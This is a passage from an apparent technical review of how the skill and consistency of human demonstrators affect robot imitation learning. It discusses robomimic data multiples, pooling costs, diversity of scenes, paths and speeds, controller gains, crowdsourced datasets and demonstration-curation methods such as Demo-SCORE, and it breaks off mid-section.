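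### Converting skill into numbers of demonstrations

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) expressed the gap between robomimic's operators as a data multiple, which is how many times as many demonstrations one training set needs as another for their policies to succeed equally often. Unlike a success rate, this helps a team decide how many demonstrations to record. They compared the two better operators with the two worse ones by training 768 policies on Square and 216 on Can, varying the number of demonstrations and the share from each group. The policies used a short history and could give high probability to several distinct actions.

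The researchers ran each policy for 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds and recorded when each attempt first succeeded. They could then apply shorter time limits to the same attempts without retraining.

To calculate the multiple, they fitted a line for each share $p$ of worse demonstrations:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = c_p + \beta \ln N$$

$P$ is the success rate, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and all the lines share the slope $\beta$. Parallel lines are the same horizontal distance apart everywhere, so one number describes the gap between a set with share $p$ and an all-better set:

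$$k(p) = \exp\left(\frac{c_0 - c_p}{\beta}\right)$$

For example, if $\beta$ is 1.6 and the all-worse line lies 0.7 below the all-better line, $k(1)$ is about 1.55, so matching 40 better demonstrations takes 62 worse ones. The table gives the measured multiples for all-worse sets.

| Time limit | Square | Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
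| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

On the Square task, a team using robomimic's usual time limit of 25 seconds would conclude that it needs 55 per cent more demonstrations from the worse operators, whereas with a limit of 100 seconds it would conclude that it needs only 11 per cent more.

### Why the time limit matters so much

The worse operators were slow, and so were the policies trained on their demonstrations. On Square, worse demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long as better ones on average. Thirteen of the 100 worse demonstrations took more than 25 seconds, so a policy that reproduced one of them perfectly would fail the standard test.

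With 100 demonstrations, all-worse policies succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts within 25 seconds and in 52 per cent within 100 seconds. All-better policies improved only from 55 to 57 per cent. The longer limit removed about three quarters of the gap between the groups on the logarithmic scale of the fit.

Pauses explain little of the slowness. When Guo and colleagues removed the moments when the arm was nearly still, worse demonstrations remained 1.81 times as long as better ones. Even when all-worse policies grasped the nut once and never dropped it, they took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success. But about half of their late successes involved a second grasp or a lost grip, so mistakes caused some of the delay.

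On Can, the extra time removed only about a quarter of the gap. Of the all-worse policies' successes, 14 per cent came late, compared with 33 per cent on Square with 100 demonstrations. Most of the gap on Can therefore came from real failures rather than slow successes.

The right time limit depends on the job. A robot tidying a kitchen overnight can spend 100 seconds on a nut, but one on a production line can't. Even with the 100-second limit, all-worse policies on Square had 26 per cent fewer successes per unit of operating time.

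At the 25-second limit, a team needs 1.55 demonstrations from worse operators to match each one from better operators, and each takes 1.93 times as long to record. Recording therefore takes about three times as long in total, so replacing the better operators saves money only if the worse ones earn less than about a third as much per hour. This calculation leaves out other costs, such as training the operators and resetting the robot.

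### What pooling the operators costs

If each demonstration kept its value in a mixed dataset, a team could calculate the value of the mixture in advance. On Square at 25 seconds, a better demonstration is worth 1 and a worse one 1/1.55, or about 0.65. A half-and-half set should then need

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1.55} \approx 1.22$$

times as many demonstrations as an all-better set. In fact it needed 13 per cent more than this prediction, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 21 per cent, so the true multiple was about 1.37. A team that wanted to match 40 better demonstrations would plan for 49 mixed ones and need 55.

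Unlike the gap between the groups, this excess did not depend on the time limit, staying at 13 to 14 per cent for every limit from 20 to 200 seconds. On Can it was 9 per cent, although the interval of 1 to 17 per cent only just excludes zero.

With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, policies trained only on the better group's demonstrations succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the worse group and 47 per cent for an even mix. The mix did worse than either group alone, so no weighted average of the two groups' results can account for it. But with only 24 demonstrations, the mixed and all-worse sets did equally well.

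The excess might have come from how training selects examples. Robomimic's software draws short sequences from all recorded moments with equal probability, so slow demonstrations count for more. When the worse operators record half the demonstrations in a Square dataset, they supply 66 per cent of the training sequences. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another 576 policies, half with the usual method and half with one that gives every demonstration the same weight. The excess was 15 per cent with the usual method and 14 per cent with equal weighting, so uneven weighting probably isn't the main cause.

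A team can still benefit from keeping worse recordings it already has. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones improved the policy as much as adding about 18 better ones would have. If mixing the two had done no harm, the 40 worse ones would have been equivalent to about 26 better ones. Mandlekar and colleagues likewise found that adding worse demonstrations helped their policy that used history. Both studies suggest that a larger mixed set can be better than a small consistent one, even though a consistent set is better at the same size.

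### Pooling two good operators

Differences in skill only partly explain why pooling demonstrations from several operators lowers performance. Guo and colleagues compared policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one of the two better operators with policies trained on 20 from each. The single-operator policies did clearly better, by 0.60 on the log-odds scale, which is the difference between success rates of 20 and 31 per cent. They also estimated that the pooled set needed about 40 per cent more demonstrations to match a single operator's, with an interval of 17 to 68 per cent.

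This is compatible with the formula for effective sample size, under which 40 demonstrations by two people contain more evidence than 40 by one. That formula measures how precisely the data describe the average of all possible operators, but a robot needs only one working method of placing the nut, and a single operator shows one method 40 times. More operators could still be valuable if each chose different starting positions for the nut, but in robomimic the simulator chooses them.

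Guo and colleagues also paired each better operator with each worse one. Compared with the number predicted from the two groups' average values, two pairs needed about 30 per cent more demonstrations, one needed 5 per cent more, and one needed 15 per cent fewer. These differences are little evidence that some pairs had more compatible styles than others. The two pairs that needed the most demonstrations shared the same worse operator, whose demonstrations were also the least valuable on their own. Once the researchers allowed for the value of each person's demonstrations and the usual loss from pooling, nearly all the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance.

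The individual results also show that the skill labels are rough. One operator labeled "okay" produced slightly less valuable demonstrations than one labeled "worse", although this comparison is based on only three training runs per person.

These measurements come from four main operators and two simulated tasks, with policies that received exact object positions instead of camera images. The intervals show how much the results vary when policies are retrained on the same recordings. They don't cover variation between operators, which four people are too few to estimate. On Square, the fitted lines were not quite parallel, which suggests that the all-worse multiple may grow with dataset size. It would therefore be risky to extend a multiple of 1.55 from 100 demonstrations to 10,000.

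A smaller experiment confirmed the effect of the time limit using diffusion policies, which construct a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. With 100 demonstrations, all-better diffusion policies succeeded 75 per cent of the time within 25 seconds and 76 per cent within 100 seconds, while all-worse ones succeeded 62 and 75 per cent of the time. The experiment did not settle whether pooling also harms diffusion policies. The estimated excess was about 11 per cent at 25 seconds, but the interval ran from −9 to 35 per cent. The original type of policy gave an equally uncertain result in this experiment, so the uncertainty is probably due to a lack of data rather than to diffusion policies being unaffected by pooling.

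### Compatibility between demonstrators

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues argued in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) that the value of a demonstration depends on the data already collected. They found that adding new demonstrations could raise or lower the success rate, depending on who had recorded them, so they measured how compatible each one was with a policy trained on the existing set.

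A demonstration's compatibility with an existing policy is different from its quality. Suppose the policy grips the nut on the left. A clumsy demonstration that grips on the left may fit it better than a flawless one that grips on the right, even though training only on the demonstrations of the operator who grips on the right would produce the better policy.

An engineer can use the measure to filter demonstrations after recording, or to show operators where they depart from the existing policy so that they can adapt. Gandhi and colleagues tested the second use in two simulated environments and on a real robot arm. In the best case, detailed feedback to new operators raised the policy's success rate by 25 percentage points with only five new demonstrations. This suggests that operators partly choose their style and can change it with a little guidance.

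Using an existing policy as the standard is risky because it means judging compatibility by the first operator's habits. If that person always grips the nut in an awkward place, a better grip will look like a mistake. An engineer could reduce this risk by comparing several operators' methods before choosing one as the standard.

### Consistent actions and varied situations

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) argued in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that two properties of a dataset matter besides state coverage. These are action divergence, which is how much the actions disagree in similar states, and how varied the transitions from one state to the next are. They criticised the common idea that a good dataset covers as many states as possible.

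A simple calculation shows how pooling affects the first property. For a given state, the variance of the recorded actions has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within operators} + \text{variance between operators' averages}$$

If each operator's grip position varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the variance within operators is 0.25 cm². If half of the operators aim 3 cm to the left of the nut's centre and half aim 3 cm to the right, the variance between operators is 9 cm². Disagreement between operators then accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in the pooled data. Checking each person's recordings separately would not reveal this disagreement, because each operator is consistent.

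Variety in states is different from inconsistency in actions. A hundred demonstrations could have the nut in a hundred places and always the same grip, or the nut in one place and several grips. In practice the two are hard to separate, and Belkhale and colleagues found that increasing the variety of states often makes the actions less consistent. For example, an operator who has to reach a nut in the far corner of the table may need a new grip. They also found that more varied transitions improved performance only until the data became too sparse to cover them.

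Their measures often predicted how well a policy would perform, but they concluded that a complete measurement is difficult for real datasets. Actions can only be compared in similar states, and two camera images are almost never the same. A policy's error on held-out demonstrations isn't a reliable substitute for testing the robot. When Mandlekar and colleagues used this error to choose among versions of a policy, the chosen version succeeded at least 10 per cent less often, in relative terms, than the best one, and sometimes it never succeeded.

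### Judging demonstrations by their smoothness

An approach that needs less computation is to look only at the movement. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) starts from the observation that inexperienced operators make abrupt corrections and oscillate. Its score is the sum of the squared strengths of all the frequencies in the path of the robot's hand. A low score is supposed to indicate a smooth demonstration.

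They checked the score against robomimic's labels, counting "better" as 3, "okay" as 2 and "worse" as 1. After they removed the half of the demonstrations with the highest scores, the remaining demonstrations on Square had an average label of 2.47. Random removal would give about 2, and perfect removal 2.67. Two ranking methods that require more resources reached 2.34 and 2.30.

The score agrees well with the labels, but smoothness may not be the reason. A standard identity, Parseval's theorem, relates the sum over all frequencies to the original path:

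$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} |X_k|^2 = T \sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_t|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the hand's position at step $t$, $X_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The right side doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so if the published formula is applied exactly as written, a smooth path and a jerky one through the same points receive the same score. The score does depend on the number of steps, so a demonstration that visits similar positions but takes 1.93 times as long scores about 3.7 times as high. Since the worse operators were much slower, duration alone could explain much of the agreement. A comparison with a ranking by duration would show whether the frequencies add anything.

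### Variety of scenes

Some engineers tell operators to vary as much as possible, while others insist on one standard method. Evidence supports both approaches, partly because "variety" can refer to the scene, the path of the arm or the speed of the movement.

The evidence is most favourable for varied scenes. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of more than a million demonstrations that the company AgiBot had collected with one type of robot. They trained copies of one policy on different tenths of the data, then trained each copy further on the same demonstrations of four tasks, such as pouring water and folding shorts. Real robots then attempted the tasks, and the researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

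| Tenth of the data used first | Main restriction | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the settings | Fewer scenes | 0.33 |
| The most relevant tenth of the tasks | Fewer skills | 0.36 |
| A random tenth of the demonstrations of every task | Neither | 0.46 |

The unrestricted set gave the best results even though only 59 per cent of its demonstrations contained the skills that the four tasks required, compared with 71 per cent for the relevant tasks. When the researchers changed the objects and surroundings, it led the set with fewer scenes by 0.13 and the set with fewer skills by 0.08. They concluded that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills for coping with unfamiliar conditions.

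The conclusion that variety helps is better supported than the ranking of the two kinds of variety. The two restricted sets differed by only about 0.05 under the changed conditions, and a random tenth of the settings probably contains fewer tasks as well as fewer scenes. Several of the researchers work for AgiBot, which has an interest in showing that its dataset is useful.

### Variety of paths

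Varying the route to the same object has mixed effects. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured the variety of routes as follows:

1. They keep only the parts of each demonstration in which the arm moves freely, such as the approach to a cube.
2. They mark 50 evenly spaced points along each path, which removes differences in speed.
3. They shift, rotate and rescale the paths so that only their shapes relative to the target differ.
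4. They calculate the main independent patterns of variation and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each.

The geometric entropy is then

$$H_G = \ln d_{\text{eff}} + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Bigr)$$

where $q_j$ is pattern $j$'s share of the total variance. The number $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 if all the variation follows one pattern and 2 if it is split equally between two. Spreading the same variance over twice as many equal patterns therefore adds 0.69 to the entropy, as does doubling the variance.

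A motion-planning program generated the simulated demonstrations, so the researchers could vary the route precisely. They made the arm pass through a point on a circle above the target. In a cube-stacking task, the entropy was 2.90 with no detour and 3.67 with a wide circle and random directions. The same circle with one fixed direction raised it only to 3.00, so a long detour adds little variety if every demonstration takes the same one.

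Diffusion policies trained on these data often did best at a moderate entropy. If the demonstrations varied too little, they contained no examples to follow when the arm left the usual route, while too much variety led the policies to mix up or blend different routes. The best entropy fell as the number of demonstrations grew from 100 to 1,000, presumably because a larger dataset already covers more situations. For a large, extensively pretrained policy, success declined as the entropy rose.

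Three people also recorded demonstrations on a real arm, 100 at each of five levels of variety. In the cube task, success again peaked at a middle level, but in two easier tasks it declined steadily as variety increased. Luo and colleagues propose that the more capable the learner already is at a task, the less variety it needs. This explains their results, but they derived it from those same results. They suggest testing capability in advance by training on low-variety demonstrations, which would let others check the prediction on new tasks.

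The pattern is consistent with the trade-off that Belkhale and colleagues described, in which more routes show the robot more positions but also more ways to act from each. Diffusion policies can represent several routes and still got worse, so this ability does not fully protect a policy. One likely reason is that splitting 100 demonstrations among four routes leaves only 25 examples of each.

The entropy $H_G$ uses only variances, so it can't always show whether routes conflict. If half the operators pass a post on the left and half on the right, the variances can be exactly the same as those from a continuous spread of routes. An engineer would have to plot the paths to tell the two cases apart.

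### Variety of speed

Shi and colleagues agree that operators' differences can harm learning, but they attribute the harm to differences in speed and argue that different routes are worth keeping. If one operator moves the arm at 10 cm per second and another at 5, a policy that predicts 0.8 seconds of actions at once has to learn a movement of 8 cm from one demonstration and 4 cm from the other. The training data then pairs the same image with two different movements, even though both operators follow the same path.

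To test this, they estimated the usual speed for each situation and sped up or slowed down the demonstrations to bring them closer to it. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as they had gained from using 2.5 times as much data in the first stage of training. This is good evidence that inconsistent speed is harmful in these tasks. It doesn't show how much of the harm comes from differences between people, because the adjustment also removes variation within each person's demonstrations. It also doesn't support the claim about routes, because they never tried removing the variety of routes. The adjustment is unsuitable for tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

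Inconsistent speed could explain some of the harm from pooling demonstrations in robomimic, where the worse operators took almost twice as long as the better ones. Guo and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but did not retrain their policies on demonstrations with matched speeds. If the 13 per cent excess disappeared in such a test, speed would be the likely cause; otherwise, differences in grip or route would be more likely.

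## Observations from large data-collection operations

Most laboratory studies of robot teachers last an hour or two, but some companies employ people to teach robots for weeks at a time. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes such an operation at AgiBot, whose dataset Shi and colleagues used. Its operators have recorded more than 200,000 hours of demonstrations for more than 20,000 tasks.

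The study's main findings about operators and policies come from much smaller samples.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Operators speed up for weeks | Work logs | 6 operators, 5 to 7 weeks |
| Headsets cause discomfort sooner than screens | Device test | 9 sessions per device |
| Policies copy detours | Controlled policy test | 4 policies, 100 demonstrations each |
| Policies can't guess what only the operator knew | Controlled policy test | 30 attempts for each of 3 ways of demonstrating |

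The team uses the full records mainly to estimate what kinds of task operators perform. The authors run the operation they describe, which gives them access that outsiders lack but also a reason to present their methods favourably.

### Learning over weeks

Six operators using flat screens increased their output from about 180–400 successful items per hour of effective work to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. According to the Maniformer team, novices tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlap movements, for example by turning the waist while reaching with an arm.

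People practice much less in laboratory experiments. The novices in the mug experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues could start recording after ten minutes of practice if they had succeeded 20 times. If the AgiBot logs are typical, such experiments capture only the start of a long learning curve. However, the logs have no comparison group, so better software or easier items could explain some of the improvement. The logs also cover only people who kept working, and those who struggled may have left.

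These changes make it unclear what an equal mix of early and late data means. Suppose an operator improves from 300 items per hour to 900, so that each item takes 4 seconds instead of 12. If the dataset contains 1,000 demonstrations from each period, the early ones supply three quarters of the recorded moments and therefore three quarters of the training weight. Ten hours from each period would supply equal numbers of moments, but 3,000 early demonstrations and 9,000 late ones.

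The recorded actions also change over time. In the same situation, an operator may move only the waist in the first week but both the waist and the arm in the sixth. Training on both periods together may therefore reduce a policy's performance, as combining data from two different operators did in robomimic. However, early recordings may contain more mistakes followed by recoveries, which a policy needs in its training data.

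A brief search of one preprint archive found no study that trains policies on early and late sessions by the same operators. Such a study could train one policy on first-week demonstrations, one on sixth-week demonstrations and one on an equal mix, keeping the task, robot and number of demonstrations the same. If the policy trained on the mix did worse than both of the others, inconsistency between the early and late demonstrations would be the likely cause. If its performance fell between theirs, the difference in skill might be enough to explain the result.

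### Discomfort within a session

Operators can get worse within a day even while they improve from week to week. In the AgiBot device test, people worked for an average of 62 minutes with a flat screen, 63 minutes with a 3D screen and 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset before they reported discomfort.

These averages exclude four unusually short sessions, which lasted 17 and 25 minutes with the 3D screen and 3 and 8 minutes with the headset. Including them lowers the averages to about 54 minutes for the screen and 16 minutes for the headset. The short sessions matter for planning breaks because they show how soon some people need to stop.

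The Maniformer team recorded when discomfort began, not whether the demonstrations got worse, so the test doesn't show when an engineer should stop using an operator's data. But since operators take weeks to improve with practice and discomfort can set in within an hour, giving more weight to recent recordings makes more sense across weeks than within a shift.

### How equipment puts detours into successful demonstrations

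Some clumsy movements come from the equipment. In a simulated reaching test, operators took about 13 seconds to reach a 2 cm target. Adding a 200-millisecond delay raised this to 26 seconds, and an 800-millisecond delay raised it to about 62. When the picture lags behind the robot, operators notice an overshoot late, wait for the picture to catch up, and then steer back. Some filters also delayed the robot's movement by more than 200 milliseconds at certain frequencies, even though they took less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute.

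Awkward controls also add time. The median time to pick an item up from the floor and place it on a table behind the robot was 35.7 seconds when hand controllers operated every part of the robot. It fell to 16.7 seconds when software controlled the waist and the operator's headset steered the base and head.

To test whether policies copy the resulting movements, the Maniformer team trained four policies to move blocks with two arms. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 per cent contained pauses and detours. The table compares the 0 and 80 per cent policies. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so high jerk means rough motion.

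| Measure | No detours | 80% with detours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations | 0.83 m | 1.04 m | 0.21 m |
| Wrist path of the policy | 0.94 m | 1.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Joint jerk in the demonstrations | 3.29 rad/s³ | 5.46 rad/s³ | 2.17 rad/s³ |
| Joint jerk of the policy | 3.23 rad/s³ | 4.21 rad/s³ | 0.98 rad/s³ |
| Time the policy needed | 25.3 s | 32.6 s | 7.3 s |

The policy kept about 90 per cent of the extra path length but only 45 per cent of the extra jerk. A successful demonstration can therefore teach a bad habit. Success is judged over the whole attempt, but behaviour cloning learns from every recorded moment, whether or not it helped. If an operator swings the arm wide for one second and then places the block correctly, a robot that records 20 times a second gains 20 examples of swinging wide.

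A likely explanation is that the jerks are mostly random and partly average out, whereas detours that usually go the same way act as a bias. The team did not test this, but the result suggests that smoothing the recordings would leave much of the harm.

Jerk may also be a poor early warning. With 20 per cent detours, the policy's jerk was almost unchanged, but the mismatch in speed between consecutive predicted action sequences had already risen from 0.36 to 0.58, so the policy changed speed more abruptly each time it replanned.

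The experiment used one task and one type of policy, and the team acknowledges that some of its policy results rest on a single training run. It tested the effect of detours but did not measure how common they are in AgiBot's recordings. Earlier, *AnyTeleop* (2023) found that a learner did better on most tasks with demonstrations from the researchers' own control system than with those from an older one. The researchers attributed this partly to smoother movements.

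### What the operator knew and the camera did not

Some long movements, such as leaning over to look for an object, serve a purpose. Maniformer tested their value by placing a block outside the robot's initial view and requiring the robot to pick it up with the nearer hand. Operators demonstrated the task in three ways.

| How the operator found the block | Correct hand | Block picked up and placed |
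|---|---|---|
| Saw it directly while standing in the scene | 50% | 33% |
| Knew its position in advance, but had the same view as the robot | 53% | 40% |
| Leaned the robot over to look, then chose a hand | 100% | 60% |

In the first two cases, the recorded images didn't show where the block was when the operator chose a hand, so the policy could only guess. More demonstrations or a longer memory wouldn't help, because the information was never recorded. When the demonstrations included the search, the policy looked before choosing a hand.

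With 30 attempts for each method, the improvement in choosing a hand is far too large to be due to chance. The increase in complete successes, from 40 to 60 per cent, is less certain. Even with the correct hand, the robot failed to complete the task in 12 of its 30 attempts.

Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, found a similar effect with small wheeled robots that push boxes into a hole. An operator recorded one dataset while looking at the whole workspace and another while seeing only the live picture from the robot's own camera, each with about an hour of driving. Every policy they tested did substantially better when trained on the restricted-view dataset, even though the operator could not plan around boxes and robots outside the picture.

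Giving the operator the robot's view helped in the box-pushing study but made almost no difference in the AgiBot test when the operator already knew where the block was. The box-pushing operator, however, had to find boxes through the camera, so the search became part of the recording. The important condition is probably that the operator's decisions depend on recorded information, whatever display the operator uses.

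The policy must also remember that information for long enough. The box-pushing policy used about one second of past images, while a person can remember a box seen ten seconds earlier. Restricting the view does not remove this advantage. The evidence is limited because one operator recorded all the demonstrations for a task and each score averages only three runs. If the operator recorded the restricted dataset last, practice may explain some of the improvement.

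A filter that rejects long or slow demonstrations could remove useful searches as well as unnecessary detours. An engineer can't tell the two apart by length alone and would have to check why the operator took the longer path.

### How controller settings change the recorded action

Even two operators who move the arm identically can produce different training data. In many systems, the recorded action is a target position for each joint, and a controller turns it into a torque:

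$$\tau = K_p(q_d - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q_d$ is the target angle, $q$ is the actual angle and $\dot q$ is the joint's speed. The formula leaves out the torque that counteracts gravity. The stiffness $K_p$ sets how hard the controller pulls the joint towards the target, and the damping $K_d$ sets how strongly it resists motion. Engineers call these two settings gains.

Suppose a nearly stationary joint has to push with a torque of 2 newton-metres. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, the target must be 0.02 radians ahead of the joint. With a stiffness of 20, it must be 0.1 radians ahead, so the same movement is recorded with different targets. Stiffness also changes the effect of a policy's mistakes. An error of 0.01 radians in the target changes the torque by 1 newton-metre at the higher stiffness and by 0.2 at the lower.

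*Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) used this relation to recalculate the targets for nearly identical simulated movements under many combinations of gains. Behaviour cloning succeeded most often with low stiffness and high damping, a statistically significant advantage in all six tasks. Prediction error is therefore a poor criterion for choosing gains, since policies trained with these gains predicted the recorded targets less accurately than policies trained with stiff gains, but the robot's joints reacted less to each error.

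To check whether operators find soft controls unpleasant, the researchers had 12 people push a box with a real arm in 1,297 trials, without telling them which gains were in use. Low stiffness and high damping gave success rates and ratings at least comparable to those of the other settings. Participants had first adjusted how strongly their hand movements affected the target, which probably compensated for the slower response. Finally, the researchers recorded 100 real demonstrations with each of four extreme settings, and the soft, damped setting again produced the best policy.

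The Maniformer team also found that operators succeeded more often with compliant control, which lets the robot yield to contact. Experienced operators using it succeeded in all 30 attempts at opening a door, wiping a whiteboard and carrying a box, compared with 80 to 87 per cent of attempts with stiff position control. The team trained no policies on these demonstrations, so this result concerns only the operators' performance, whereas the results from Bronars and colleagues also concern learning.

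Joint-angle readings can also differ between robots. A badly calibrated robot may record a joint at 30 degrees as 34 degrees. If the action is a change of angle, such as 5 more degrees, the error affects the recorded state but cancels out of the action. To test the effect of such errors, the Maniformer team added fixed errors to the joint readings in demonstrations of moving a test tube between racks. The success rate in the precise part of the task was 63.3 per cent with 100 correct demonstrations and 66.7 per cent with 25 correct and 75 altered ones.

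When all 100 demonstrations contained errors, the success rate fell to 26.7 per cent, or to 20 per cent when the errors averaged zero across the dataset. Positive and negative errors did not cancel out because each demonstration still contained one. A policy also failed in all 30 attempts on a robot that was itself miscalibrated. Concluding that 25 good demonstrations can compensate for 75 clumsy ones would be risky, because clumsiness changes the actions as well as the readings.

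### What volunteers choose to record

Paid operators usually record what their employer assigns, but *RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) let volunteers choose what to record. The team left a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks, and 231 volunteers recorded 817 episodes. They had two tasks to choose from each day, such as picking up a sweet, which they could keep.

Volunteers spent 54.2 per cent of the time on the offered tasks, 9.6 per cent on a tutorial and 36.1 per cent on free play, such as using the robot to unwrap a sweet. When two tasks were almost equally difficult, they spent twice as long picking up the brand of sweet that most people preferred in a separate survey as they did picking up the other brand. When the same sweet was available in an open bin and a closed bag, they spent more than four times as long on the bag as on the bin.

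The researchers attribute this last result to the appeal of a challenge. But they measured time spent, and opening a bag takes much longer than reaching into a bin, so volunteers may not have chosen the bag four times as often. Volunteers who looked at the leaderboard gave more and better demonstrations. This doesn't show that the leaderboard motivated them, because keen volunteers may have been more likely to look at it.

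The researchers then trained policies on expert demonstrations alone, on a mix of expert and volunteer data, and on the mix followed by further training on expert data. The last two rows give partial progress because no policy completed either task.

| Task | Experts only | Mix | Mix, then experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred sweet | 37.5% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Less popular sweet | 42.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
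| Chocolate | 20.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Sweet in open bin beside the bag | 20.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Jelly bean dispenser | 48.9% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Sweet in closed bag | 5.4% | 17.1% | 22.1% |

Simply adding the volunteers' data lowered the score on four of the six tasks. The further training on expert data reversed most of these losses, but not on the jelly bean task, where the volunteers' methods varied especially widely. Volunteers had spent 1.5 times as long on that task as on the chocolate task beside it, but the extra time did not yield more useful data. Unlike the experts' recordings, some of the volunteers' showed a person dropping an object and grasping it again, and the policies learned to regrasp dropped objects.

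### What distributed teams choose to record

*DROID* (2024), by Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, describes a larger dataset collected by 50 people at 13 institutions. These collectors chose their own scenes and listed the possible tasks in each. The researchers worried that people would favour easy tasks and nearby objects, so software picked a task from the list at random for every attempt. It also prompted collectors from time to time to move the robot, change the lighting, or add and remove objects.

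Random selection balances attempts among the listed tasks, but it can't add tasks that nobody listed, and it doesn't balance successes. About 16,000 of the roughly 92,000 attempts failed, and the researchers excluded these from policy training. If collectors succeed at one task every time and at another half the time, equal numbers of prompts will produce twice as many usable demonstrations of the first. The researchers did not compare their procedure with free choice of tasks, so its effect on the bias is unknown.

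The concern about easy tasks seems to conflict with the café volunteers' interest in hard ones. One possible reason is that an easy task is dull for a volunteer who plays for a few minutes, but a relief for a DROID collector, who typically recorded up to 100 attempts in a scene before moving on.

Letting many people choose scenes seems to have helped the policies. Khazatsky and colleagues compared 7,362 demonstrations from the 20 most heavily recorded scenes with an equally large random sample from the whole dataset. When they changed the test conditions, for example by adding unfamiliar objects, policies trained with the random sample did better. This agrees with the AgiBot result on varied scenes, but the random sample probably also included more collectors and tasks.

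DROID records who collected each demonstration, and the project lasted 12 months, so researchers might be able to compare the same people's early and late work. They would have to separate the effect of practice from the effect of changing scenes, because collectors moved to a new scene after about 20 minutes of recording.

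## Tests of algorithms built for imperfect human data

A team with a large mixed dataset usually can't ask its operators to record everything again, but it can change how the robot learns from the recordings. Behaviour cloning gives every recorded moment the same weight, which makes sense if they all come from one good source. The algorithms below make weaker assumptions, such as that people differ only in how noisy they are, and each algorithm helps only as far as its assumption is true.

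### Selecting demonstrations by what the robot does with them

A demonstration can succeed and still teach the robot to fail. For example, a person may be able to lift a spoon by the edge of its bowl, while a robot that copies this grip keeps dropping it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the robot's own attempts to find such demonstrations. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

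1. The robot trains a policy on all the demonstrations, and the engineer saves copies of it at several stages of training.
2. Each copy attempts the task many times, and the engineer records which attempts succeed.
3. For each copy except the last, a small neural network learns to predict from the robot's joint readings at a single moment whether the attempt will succeed. The engineer keeps the network that best predicts the outcomes of the last copy's attempts.
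4. This network scores every moment of the original demonstrations. The engineer discards the demonstrations whose average score is below a threshold.
5. The robot trains a new policy on the rest.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated square-nut task. They mixed demonstrations by one skilled person with demonstrations by two programs that gripped the nut differently. All the demonstrations succeeded. The table gives average success rates over six such mixtures.

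| Method | 100 attempts per saved copy | 10 attempts per saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all demonstrations | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Add the robot's successful attempts | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Label all data by outcome | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Demo-SCORE | 94.4% | 92.0% |

Even the smaller version of Demo-SCORE, which needed 80 attempts in total, including 50 by the last copy, did better than the alternatives did with 400. The method discarded between 16 and 67 per cent of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. The average fell to 88.5 per cent when the network was not checked against a different copy's attempts.

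In tests on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts per policy, the success rate rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to the café volunteers' jelly bean recordings, mixed with 100 expert demonstrations. The resulting policy completed the whole task in 20 per cent of attempts, while the policy trained on all the data never did. The researchers did not compare it with a policy trained on the expert demonstrations alone. That would have been a harder test, because in the café study the experts' data had worked much better than the mix.

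Demo-SCORE assumes that the robot fails because a demonstrated strategy is unreliable, but it could also fail because a situation is rare in the demonstrations. Suppose only five of 100 demonstrations have the nut in the far corner of the table. The first policy fails there because five examples are too few. The network may then learn that reaching into the corner predicts failure, and the filter will remove the robot's only five examples of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reduce the range of situations covered, and they recommend it for the last stage of training. The method can also fail if the first policy never succeeds. On the jelly bean task, they avoided this problem by scoring parts of the task separately.

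Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, object that a classifier of this kind finds behaviour that accompanies failure without establishing which demonstrations caused it. They estimate how the robot's expected result would change if training gave one demonstration slightly more weight:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\bigl((s',a'),(s,a)\bigr)\right]$$

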